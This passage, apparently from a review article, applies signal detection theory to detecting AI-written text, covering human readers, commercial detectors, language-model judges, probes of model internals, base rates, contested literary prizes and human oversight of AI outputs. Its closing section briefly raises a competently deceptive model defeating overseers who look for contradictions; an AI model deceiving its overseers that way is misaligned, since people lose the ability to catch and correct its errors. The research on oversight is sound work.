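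The study of judgment strategies by Zaitsu and colleagues is relevant to what training should teach, although it involved no training. In it, 390 participants explained how they had judged the texts, and the researchers used a language model to sort these explanations into four groups.

| Strategy | Participants | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition, with no reason given | 61 | 41% |
| Style, such as phrasing and sentence endings | 65 | 43% |
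| Syntax, such as conjunctions and links between sentences | 48 | 44% |
| Overall patterns, such as structure and originality | 216 | 45% |

The researchers conclude that attention to overall patterns is associated with better performance than attention to style. But the groups' scores differ by at most four percentage points, or about a third of a text per person. Seven of the eight texts were AI-generated, so a group could also gain those four points by answering "AI" slightly more often. These figures are not enough to calculate d' for the groups.

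The statistical evidence is doubtful too. The estimate for the group of 216 is about twice as uncertain as the estimate for the group of 61, though the larger group should give the more precise one. The labels in the results table may have been switched, in which case the one reliable difference would not be between the strategies the researchers name. Sorting the explanations with a different language model also produced different groups. Zaitsu and colleagues recommend an experiment that randomly assigns people a strategy, which would be a much better test.

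### Confidence

Misplaced confidence can do more harm than low sensitivity, because a teacher who knows that a judgment is a guess is unlikely to act on it. The trainee teachers tested by Fleckenstein and colleagues were right 49% of the time, but their average confidence was 77%. The experienced teachers were also overconfident. The scale ran from 50% ("I guessed") to 100%, so someone who was guessing but habitually ticked the middle would appear overconfident by 25 points. Even so, the trainees could have reported that they were guessing, and most of the time they did not. They were about 10 points less confident when they answered "AI" than when they answered "human", which suggests some reluctance to accuse.

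In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, the freelancers without relevant experience performed close to chance, with a d' of 0.13, while the experts had a d' of 3.2. Their confidence ratings differed only slightly, averaging 4.03 out of 5 for the first group and 4.39 for the experts. The experts became less confident as the task got harder, averaging 4.21 for the first o1-pro batch.

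Confidence also doesn't reliably identify the better judgments within a group. Among the teachers and students tested by Waltzer and colleagues, confidence did not predict accuracy, either before the test or on individual pairs, and participants' estimates of their own scores afterwards did not predict it either. Doru's experts were right in 73% of the decisions they felt rather sure about and 62% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

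Signal detection theory predicts that accuracy rises with confidence when d' is above zero, because texts far from the criterion are the easiest to classify. A rater with a negative d' is less accurate when more confident, because the texts that seem most human to that rater are the most likely to be AI-generated.

Milička and colleagues found that, without feedback, participants' accuracy fell as their confidence rose, and their most confident answers were right less than half the time. The group's average d' was slightly positive, so a minority with firm but mistaken ideas about AI writing probably produced much of the effect. With feedback, the most confident answers were usually right. The relation between confidence and accuracy differed between the two groups by about three standard errors.

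Feedback made participants' confidence a better predictor of whether they were right. It barely changed their average confidence, which was 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without it.

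## How human raters compare with software on the same task

A reader who scores near chance may be missing evidence of who wrote the texts, or the texts may contain none. If a program can sort the same texts correctly, the evidence must exist. In the short-story experiment, a regression on twelve features and GPT-5 itself both did far better than people. A program's failure is less informative, since software can also miss evidence.

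### Long documents and the newest models

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. The documents included student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, and averaged 751 words. Each model saw one document at a time, without internet access or labelled examples. It had to quote evidence, weigh it and estimate what share of the prose an AI had written. The researchers counted a share of 0.5 or more as an "AI" answer. They also ran Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for this task.

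| System | Hit rate, fully AI texts | False alarm rate, English human texts | d' (computed) | c (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 5.5 | +0.8 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | 5.7 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 5.3 | +0.4 |

Of 9,687 human texts, Gemini 4 Carbon mislabelled one and Pangram none. With so few errors, the small differences in d' mean little, because they depend on the log-linear correction and on the extreme tails of the bell curves. The differences in c are easier to interpret. All four systems answer "AI" only when the evidence is strong, but Sol and Opus have a somewhat lower threshold than the other two, so they catch more AI texts and make more false alarms. The five expert freelancers described earlier did about as well by majority vote, but they judged only 150 human articles,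 too few to establish a false alarm rate below about 2%.

One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. The models may have seen the public datasets in training, but memory does not seem to explain their scores. On 200 stories published or generated after the models' training data ended, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 98.7% of the time and Sol 96.5%, only 0.5 and 1.6 points below their scores on the older fiction. Agreement was weaker on news articles from November 2026, where Gemini 4 Carbon labelled as AI only 78% of the articles that Pangram did. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so either system could be wrong.

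General models became this good only recently. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) labelled the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%. These averages weight human and AI prose equally, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. For an unbiased judge, they correspond to d' values of about 0.25, 1.35 and 3.2. GPT-4o did about as well as ordinary readers in many single-text studies, although its sensitivity could have been higher than 0.25 if it strongly favoured one answer.

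The models do less well when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Carbon, Sol and Opus 5.5 labelled the prose of these texts "AI" 81% to 83% of the time. Because the false alarm rate is the same for both kinds of text, this lower hit rate makes their d' 1.0 to 1.3 lower than for fully AI texts. Part of this shortfall comes from the labels. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, but the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words, so calling such a text human is arguably correct. The researchers did not score Pangram on these texts, because it labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

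### German chat messages

Laubrock obtained very different results with much shorter texts. German students wrote chat messages for a lab course, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages on the same topics. The prompts asked for spontaneous messages that could appear in a real group chat. The models also wrote some messages in a particular student's style and revised these after students pointed out what still sounded artificial.

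In a pilot, four commercial models judged each message under five versions of the prompt and rated their confidence. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages "AI" under any version. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Although all four hit rates were low, the confidence ratings show that the models did not all fail in the same way.

| Judge of the chat messages | AUC | d' |
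|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 to 0.34 | −1.19 to −0.58* |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 to 0.73 | 0.11 to 0.87* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.47 to 1.00* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.81* |
| Human readers | 0.82 | 1.29* |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.89* | 1.73 |
| EditLens, a trained detector | 0.57 | 0.25* |

An asterisk marks a computed value, and the ranges cover the five prompts.

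Opus 4.6 could distinguish AI messages from human ones but was very strongly biased toward answering "human". If its curves for the two kinds of message have equal widths, a hit rate of 16% and a d' between 0.70 and 1.81 imply a c of about +1.3 to +1.9. On a balanced set, it would then score 56% to 58%, compared with 64% to 82% with the same sensitivity and no bias. GPT-5.4-mini rated the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, so making it readier to answer "AI" would not help.

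Human readers did better than most of the software on these messages, and much better than readers in single-text studies, where d' is typically 0.4. The human readers' AUC comes from a separate, unpublished experiment. If the researchers averaged ratings over many readers before calculating the AUC, it measures the group's performance and overstates what one reader can do.

### What a model represents and what it answers

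For the main study, Laubrock used six small open models, whose internal states researchers can record. Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of text (pretraining), then train it further on example dialogues and preferred answers to make it a useful assistant. Laubrock compared each model before and after this further training, using the chat messages (cut to 25 words), segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters.

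Each model had to answer with the German word for "human" or "AI". Laubrock used the difference between the two words' log probabilities as a graded rating, calculated the AUC from these ratings and converted it to d'. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, but the ratings still varied, so they could show sensitivity that the one-word answers did not.

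Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a text's author from the model's internal activity. The table gives the median d' for each set of texts. The medians for the answers were computed from the published values.

| Texts | Probes | Answers after pretraining only | Answers after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
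| Textbook summaries | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The models therefore encoded differences between human and AI texts that they did not use, or used wrongly, when answering. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled texts, whereas the models had to answer without examples. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. The information was fairly simple, since classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes on the chat messages.

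Further training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d' fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a model's two versions. With three different wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, but d' fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Any single model may therefore differ from the average.

After this training, most of the models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI in the chat messages, even though the human messages contained more long words and the AI messages more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suggests the models may have learned an outdated idea of AI writing as formal and impersonal. Some human readers, such as the participants in the Czech experiment who expected AI to write formally, seem to make the same mistake.

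Laubrock also ran the test of signal detection theory described earlier, deliberately changing the bias to check whether d' stayed the same. Adding a sentence that gave the share of AI texts as 80% rather than 20% lowered c by 1.19 on average but changed d' by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. The theory therefore describes these models' judgments reasonably well.

### Why the results differ

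Three of the pilot models also appear in the study by Desai and colleagues. On the 860-document sample, GPT-5.4 labelled the prose correctly 81% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 about 84%. Two thirds of those documents had AI prose, so a model that recognised only 16% of it could not have scored above 43%, even with no false alarms. The same models must therefore have answered "AI" far more readily on those documents than on the German messages, and their age cannot explain the pilot's low hit rates.

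The most obvious difference is the length of the texts. If every stretch of text added independent evidence of equal quality, d' would grow with the square root of the length. A 751-word document is 30 times as long as a 25-word message, so a d' of 1 on the message would become about 5.5 on the document. Real evidence is less independent because an AI repeats the same patterns, but the calculation shows how weak clues can add up to near-certainty.

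Short texts are not always hard to classify, however. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on texts by models from 2024 and 2025. On Amazon reviews of about 80 words, an earlier version of Pangram falsely flagged 0.5% of the human reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the AI ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, falsely flagged 2.4% and missed up to 5%. The researchers chose each detector's threshold using the same texts, which makes these error rates somewhat optimistic, but the reviews clearly contained plenty of evidence of whether a human or an AI wrote them. The German messages were even shorter, and their prompts asked for everyday chat rather than polished prose.

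Language may matter too. EditLens was trained on English texts and reached an AUC of 0.57 on the German chat messages, but it reached 0.99 on the German textbook summaries, so German alone does not explain the low score. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 human documents, including all the non-English ones, because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. Their false alarm rates therefore apply only to English. Their published accuracies imply that Gemini 4 Carbon labelled roughly 2% of the excluded documents "AI", and Sol about 5%. These labels may be real false alarms or correctly identified machine translations.

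The prompt can affect both sensitivity and bias. Desai and colleagues asked Sol whether a human or an AI had supplied a text's ideas. A bare question gave a hit rate of 98.9% and a false alarm rate of 22.9%, while the full prompt, with definitions and structured reasoning, gave 95.6% and 2.2%. d' rose from 3.0 to 3.7 and c went from −0.77 to +0.15, which suggests that much of the improvement came from removing a strong bias towards answering "AI". For judgments of prose, the same prompt change raised d' only from 2.9 to 3.0. On the chat messages, Opus 4.6's AUC depended heavily on the prompt, so wording may matter more when the text provides little evidence.

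The small open models need a different explanation, because they failed even on the textbook summaries, which EditLens separated almost perfectly. They had 4 to 12 billion parameters and had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Laubrock acknowledges that larger models may not show the below-chance results. To measure how much of the gap comes from length, an experiment could cut the long documents to 25, 100 and 400 words and give every version to the same models with the same prompt.

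### What this implies for a human reader

Software does well on long documents, so a d' of 0.4 is unlikely to be the highest such texts allow. How far human readers fall short is less certain, because the studies of human readers used different texts, often much shorter and generated by older models. Readers did well on the chat messages, the only collection here that both people and software judged.

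Some detection software is no better than ordinary readers. Jabarian and Imas tested an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. It flagged 86% of the news articles by GPT-4.1 as AI-generated, but also 78% of the human-written ones, so its d' was only about 0.3.

People may be unable to use the same evidence as a successful program. A word-frequency classifier adds up hundreds of small differences that it has learned from labelled texts, which no reader can do. The best general models look more promising for training readers, because they quote passages and explain what each one suggests. Desai and colleagues found that different models largely cited the same evidence about a text's prose, such as overly hedged assertions, but agreed less about which piece of evidence had decided the verdict. A model's stated reason may also not be what produced its answer, as GPT-5's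 explanations in the short-story experiment showed. To find out whether these clues help people, researchers would have to teach readers the clues and measure d' afterwards.

Such teaching could make people worse at judging other kinds of text. Laubrock trained one of the small models on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its d' reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 after training with random labels. On the chat messages, d' fell to −0.58, compared with −0.21 after random labels. Word-frequency classifiers trained on the same news also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, so the reversal comes from the texts themselves, because some features that mark AI news are more common in human chat. A person who learns to spot AI news articles could misjudge group chats for the same reason. The Czech experiment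 could not have detected this, because its participants practised and were tested on the same mixture of genres.

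## Base rates, costs and evidence from real settings

The probability that an LLM wrote a suspicious essay depends partly on the base rate, the share of texts in that setting that are AI-generated. A teacher therefore can't work out that probability from the hit rate, the false alarm rate and d' alone. Many experiments set the base rate at 50%. In a classroom or a writing competition it may be far lower, and usually nobody knows it.

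### What an "AI" verdict is worth

If 50 of 1,000 texts are AI-generated, the base rate is 5%. Rater A from the first section, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, would label 40 of the AI texts and 380 of the 950 human texts "AI". Only about 10% of these 420 verdicts would be right. The expert freelancers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* averaged a hit rate of 92.7% and a false alarm rate of 4.0% on their first batch. At those rates, they would catch 46 AI texts and mislabel 38 human ones, so about 55% of their "AI" verdicts would be right.

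| Base rate | Rater A's "AI" verdicts that are right | Experts' "AI" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 33% | 85% |
| 50% | 67% | 96% |
| 80% | 89% | 99% |

An "AI" verdict multiplies the odds that a text is AI-generated by the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. For A this ratio is 2, so odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19. For the experts the ratio is about 23.

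The ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate depends on the rater's criterion as well as on skill. Rater C has nearly twice A's sensitivity but answers "AI" to 99% of AI texts and 59% of human texts, a ratio of only 1.7. An "AI" verdict from C is therefore weaker evidence than one from A. But if 5% of texts were AI-generated, only about one in 780 of C's "human" verdicts would be wrong.

The experts' majority vote produced no false alarms on 150 human-written articles, but this result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 2%. If the rate were 2% and 5% of texts were AI-generated, only 72% of the panel's "AI" verdicts would be correct.

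### The best criterion

A rater who knows the base rate and the cost of each error can use signal detection theory to find the best criterion. The calculation uses the ratio of the AI curve's height to the human curve's height. At the criterion, the natural logarithm of this ratio is c · d', as noted earlier.

Answering "AI" pays off when the expected cost of a false alarm is lower than the expected cost of a miss. That happens when the ratio of heights exceeds

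β = (human texts / AI texts) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At the best criterion the two are equal, so c · d' = ln(β), and therefore

**c = ln(β) / d'**

With 5% AI texts and equal costs, the optimal β is 19 and its logarithm is 2.94. For a rater with A's d' of 1.09, the optimal c is then +2.70. At that criterion, the rater would catch 1.6% of the AI texts, fewer than one of the 50, and get 95.0% of all the texts right. Someone who answered "human" every time would also get 95.0% right. With A's actual c of −0.29, A would get 61% right.

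The next table keeps the base rate at 5% and varies the costs.

| Worse error | d' | Best c | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | "AI" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss, 10 times worse | 1.09 | +0.59 | 48% | 13% | 17% |
| Neither | 1.09 | +2.70 | 1.6% | 0.06% | 58% |
| A false alarm, 10 times worse | 1.09 | +4.81 | 0.001% | almost none | 92% |
| A miss, 10 times worse | 3.2 | +0.20 | 92% | 3.6% | 57% |
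| Neither | 3.2 | +0.92 | 75% | 0.6% | 87% |
| A false alarm, 10 times worse | 3.2 | +1.64 | 48% | 0.06% | 98% |

The smallest percentages are rough because they depend on the far tails of the bell curves, which no experiment with human readers has tested. Even so, a reader with a d' near 1 can't catch many AI texts without also accusing many innocent writers. Such a reader's suspicion is still useful for choosing which texts to check by other means.

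The harm of a false accusation is hard to quantify, so Jabarian and Imas propose capping the false alarm rate instead. Whoever sets the policy for detection software would choose a tolerable rate, say 0.5%, and adjust the software's threshold to stay below it. Under a 0.5% cap, a human rater with a d' of 1.09 could reach a hit rate of about 7%, and one with a d' of 3.2 could reach 73%. But the cap doesn't account for the base rate, and if only 5% of the texts were AI-generated, the weaker rater's "AI" verdicts would still be wrong more often than right.

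Jabarian and Imas also report each detector's results at the threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Under the equal-width model, this threshold sets β at 1, which is best if half the texts are AI-generated and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Few institutions that screen for AI text meet both conditions.

### Do people adjust to a stated share or a warning?

For an ideal rater told that 80% of the texts are AI-generated rather than 20%, β falls from 4 to 0.25. With a d' of 1, c should fall by ln(16), or 2.77. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives different groups of human raters different shares of AI text and measures their criteria, although it would be cheap to run.

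Laubrock ran this test on six small language models, with ln(16) as the benchmark for the change in the log-odds of their answers. Before the models were trained as assistants, their log-odds changed by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After training, the change in five of the six was 1.3 to 3.9 times the benchmark. I wouldn't infer much about people from this, since the same models gave such different results before and after training.

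The evidence on people is indirect. The psychiatrists who knew the share of AI transcripts leaned towards answering "AI", unlike the urologists, but the two groups read different texts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing the share. Kober's small study of warned and unwarned chat partners can't isolate a shift in criterion either.

In an online experiment on false news, 897 Canadian adults were randomly assigned to conditions that included explainer videos about what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce. The videos made people more willing to call news false but no better at telling false news from true. The experiment tested judgments of truth rather than authorship, but a general warning about AI text could easily have the same effect, because it gives readers a reason to be suspicious without showing them what to look for.

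Warnings can also change the texts. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), only some writers saw a warning about AI detection before submitting their work. Judges then compared pairs of texts, one from a warned writer and one from an unwarned writer, and chose the warned writer's text as the human-written one in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. If each comparison is treated as a forced choice, this is a difference of about 0.15 on the d' scale. The effect is small, but announcing checks may make the texts an institution has to judge slightly harder to classify.

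### LLM answers in a survey

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI text that real people had submitted for their own reasons. In the summer of 2025, they paid 250 Americans, recruited through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (another website for paid online tasks), to answer a survey about drones and privacy. The survey page recorded typing, copying and pasting. Two researchers separately rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each participant's answers were to come from an LLM. They treated an average above 3 as suspected LLM use.

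The raters suspected LLM use in 17.9% of the responses in the main conditions. Other checks flagged 80% of the participants whom the raters suspected. These checks flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted to using an LLM. The raters did not suspect 11 participants whom the checks flagged, and they suspected 6 whom the checks did not flag.

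Those figures are consistent with the raters suspecting 30 of the 168 participants they rated, and the checks flagging 35. If the checks were right about everyone, the raters had a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 4.5%, which gives a d' of about 2.2 and a c of about +0.6. That is far better than most readers do in experiments. The suspected LLM answers were more polished and longer (a median of 31 words against 12 on one question). Xu and Malkin think the respondents were not trying to hide anything.

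The d' may well be too high, though, because the checks used as the standard of truth were not fully independent of human judgment. The researchers devised them after reviewing every response by hand, and chose a combination that flagged all the responses they suspected. The checks would also miss a participant who photographed the questions and retyped the answers.

How often a rater's suspicion is right depends on the base rate, which differed widely between the two recruitment sites. In the basic version of the survey, the checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. With the hit and false alarm rates above, a rater's suspicion would be right 57% of the time on Prolific and 99% on Mechanical Turk.

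Xu and Malkin noticed that the raters' false alarms occurred mostly on Prolific and their misses mostly on Mechanical Turk, and they attribute this to differences in data quality. Base rates alone would produce this pattern, even if raters had the same skill and the same criterion on both sites. By my count from the published percentages, 145 of the 153 unflagged participants came from Prolific and 41 of the 46 flagged ones came from Mechanical Turk.

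### AI scripts in university exams

Scarfe and colleagues (2024) knew which texts were AI-generated, unlike the survey researchers, who had to guess who had used an LLM. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, they submitted GPT-4's answers under 33 invented student names to unsupervised exams in a psychology degree at the University of Reading. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the AI scripts, which also earned higher grades on average than the real students' work.

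Without a false alarm rate, a hit rate of 6% doesn't establish that markers had no sensitivity. Markers with no sensitivity would have this hit rate if they flagged 6% of all scripts. The ideal rater with a d' of 1.09 would also have it if about 9% of the scripts were AI-generated and both kinds of error were equally bad, but would flag only 0.4% of the human scripts. Real students' scripts can't provide a reliable false alarm rate, because some of those students may have used an LLM too.

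GPT-4 is now several generations old, and markers have had years to become more suspicious. The result best describes how markers behaved when they had little reason to look for AI and a strong reason not to accuse anyone.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of having used AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, checked all the winning stories since 2012 and flagged those by Nazir and two other writers as at least partly AI-generated. Kejera objects that such tools are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English.

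*Granta* asked the chatbot Claude about the story. Claude's answer was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but the answer also pointed to passages that did not fit that conclusion. The magazine's publisher, Rausing (2026), quoted this in a statement and added that the criticism of these writers might itself reflect AI bias and that the truth might never be known.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use detection software. Its director-general explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) that the software is fallible and that uploading unpublished fiction raises problems of consent. Until a reliable method existed, the prize would have to operate "on the principle of trust". The foundation then interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In June it announced that it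 was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write their stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, and *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize (Repeating Islands, 2026, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*).

Readers' impressions could provide very little evidence here, either for or against a writer. At least seven people had read each winning story during the judging. If readers who aren't thinking about AI recognise only 4% of AI texts, all seven would miss one about 75% of the time, so the judges' silence is weak evidence that a person wrote the story. Public suspicion is equally weak evidence that AI wrote it. If 100 people read a human-written story and each independently has a 4% chance of a false alarm, at least one will suspect AI about 98% of the time.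 Once that person has posted the suspicion, it can influence later readers, so their judgments are no longer independent.

False alarms also add up when there are many entries. If every entrant wrote without AI, readers as good as the expert freelancers would wrongly flag about 312 of the 7,806 stories, and Rater A would flag about 3,100. Trusting the entrants is close to what the ideal rater does with evidence that weak.

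Some software has a much lower false alarm rate. At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 0.01% on English texts, screening every entry would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Desai and colleagues argue from such results that "Granta was not naive, but just a few months early". They note that the foundation cleared the author, but the benchmarks can't settle whether that review or the detector was right. Benchmarks measure errors on large collections of texts whose authorship is known, while this story is a single text chosen because it looked suspicious. Drafts and time stamps are a different kind of evidence because they record how a story was written rather than how it reads.

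### Who pays for a false accusation

Much the same thing happened that autumn to a second prizewinner, Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe. Days after he won the Caine Prize for African Writing, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost his entire story. Kundizeza denied using AI and told the Associated Press that such technology was biased (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). The organisers spent a month conducting interviews and checking drafts and time stamps, established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. Kundizeza says in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) that some people still believe the Pangram result.

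*The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. That result alone is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 11%. The far larger benchmarks are much better evidence for the detector, although they don't measure how often it errs on contemporary African fiction.

A wrongly accused writer may lose a prize, a degree or a reputation, while the accuser usually loses little. Misses also harm people, such as honest entrants who lose to an AI-written story, but that loss is spread across thousands of people. Desai and colleagues consider a false accusation far worse than a miss when teachers grade essays or judges award prizes. If false alarms don't harm the person who sets the criterion, c will tend to be too low.

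The risk may also fall unevenly. NPR reports that all the authors accused in this year's prize disputes were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, calls the bias racism. In signal detection terms, one group could suffer more false accusations because its writing looks more AI-like to the judge, or because the judge needs less evidence to call its writing AI. If a group's human texts lie half a standard deviation closer to the AI texts, a rater with a false alarm rate of 4.0% for other writers will flag 10.5% of this group's work using the same criterion. Some of Akpinar's readers took signs of a non-native speaker for signs of AI, which could have produced such a gap.

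The other way is selective checking. If people test one group's stories twice as often, that group will face twice as many false accusations, even if the judge treats every text alike. NPR notes that a 2023 study found many detectors prone to misclassifying non-native English, while most studies of Pangram, which came later, found no such errors. These studies measure the software's error rates, so they can't show whether people choose fairly which writers to test.

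Institutions can make false alarms less harmful. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants regardless of suspicion, so a wrong verdict would deprive the researchers of a usable answer but would not harm the participant. A teacher who responds to suspicion by asking every student to discuss their essay also limits the harm. A lower criterion then makes sense, because suspicion leads only to another check.

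### When nobody knows the author

Outside experiments, researchers can usually count how often readers suspect AI authorship, but not how often they are wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books three stars or fewer. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI (35.1%), and in at most 5.7% of the reviews in each of the seven other categories.

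Dibia offers several explanations. More of the books about generative AI may really be AI-generated, a difference in base rate. Their subject may make readers think of AI, which would lower the criterion. Or the books may contain clearer evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who doesn't seem to exist. Some reviewers also seem to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Without knowing which books were AI-generated, nobody can convert these percentages into hit and false alarm rates.

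Dibia points out that books from before ChatGPT can't contain its text, so any suspicion of them can only be a false alarm. A university could combine this idea with Scarfe's method by secretly adding old student essays and newly generated ones to the pile that markers receive. The old essays would give a false alarm rate and the generated ones a hit rate, under real working conditions. The old essays would have to match current assignments closely, or markers might recognise them by their age.

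## What the findings mean for human oversight of advanced models

People who oversee an AI system usually know that its output comes from a machine. Their task is to judge whether that output is wrong, unfair or unsafe, not to guess who wrote it. Someone who can't tell that a model wrote a text may still be able to find a factual error in it by looking up the claim. Poor performance at identifying AI-generated text therefore doesn't by itself show that people make poor overseers.

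### A faulty output as the signal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating oversight as signal detection. The signal is an error, which can be an inaccurate or unfair output. In the rest of this section, "signal" therefore means a faulty output instead of an AI-written text.

| | Overseer rejects or flags the output | Overseer accepts the output |
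|---|---|---|
| The output is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| The output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In oversight, sensitivity is the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A reviewer with a positive c leans towards accepting outputs, and one with a negative c leans towards rejecting them.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that checks head scans for bleeding. If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist notices, that counts as a hit for the radiologist. The radiologist makes a false alarm by overruling a correct reading. The software's own misses and false alarms determine the base rate of faulty outputs for the radiologist.

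Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must reach the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. A failure at any point lowers d'. The framework also lists the perceived cost of errors under interpretation, but in signal detection theory costs affect the criterion, not the evidence. A better display therefore won't help an overseer who notices the problem but considers stopping the system too expensive.

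Detecting a fault isn't enough to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer also needs the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. Signal detection theory measures only part of this effectiveness, since an overseer with a high d' still can't stop a system if the stop button is broken.

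Unfair outputs raise a further difficulty because counting hits and misses requires a standard of fairness, which Langer and colleagues say researchers have to choose. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) set the standard by teaching participants a rule that linked employees' performance scores to pay rises. Participants then reviewed a panel's decisions and flagged those they suspected of bias. A decision was faulty if it broke the rule, either by denying a deserved rise or by granting an undeserved one.

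Wrongly denying an employee a rise harms them, while wrongly granting one benefits them. Jakob and colleagues found in the first three of their five studies that harm had a large effect on response bias and only a small one on sensitivity. Participants suspected bias more readily when a decision hurt someone. Their expectations about typical victims of discrimination also affected the criterion. The decisions came from a fictional human panel, but people checking an AI's decisions may well react to harm the same way. They would then question many justified refusals and let undeserved favours through.

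### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI models on tasks that people can't easily check. One obstacle is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge a model's answers when they know the model is usually but not always right.

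In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

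Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better on average by always accepting its answer.

The published figures allow a rough signal detection analysis. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a hit rate of 37.5%. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. These rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about +0.6, which means that participants had some ability to recognise wrong answers but leaned clearly towards accepting the model's answers.

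Even that d' is probably too high. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had nothing to overrule. Without those cases, d' falls to about 0.4. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

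Removing participants' lean towards accepting answers would have lowered their score. With a d' of 0.6 and no bias, they would have caught 62% of the wrong answers and rejected 38% of the right ones, for an accuracy of 62%. The criterion that maximises accuracy is about +1.8, at which they would have caught only 6% of the wrong answers and scored just over 75%. Participants scored lower than the model because they had too little evidence, and a different criterion could at best have put them barely ahead. Even with a d' of 1, the best possible score would have been 78%.

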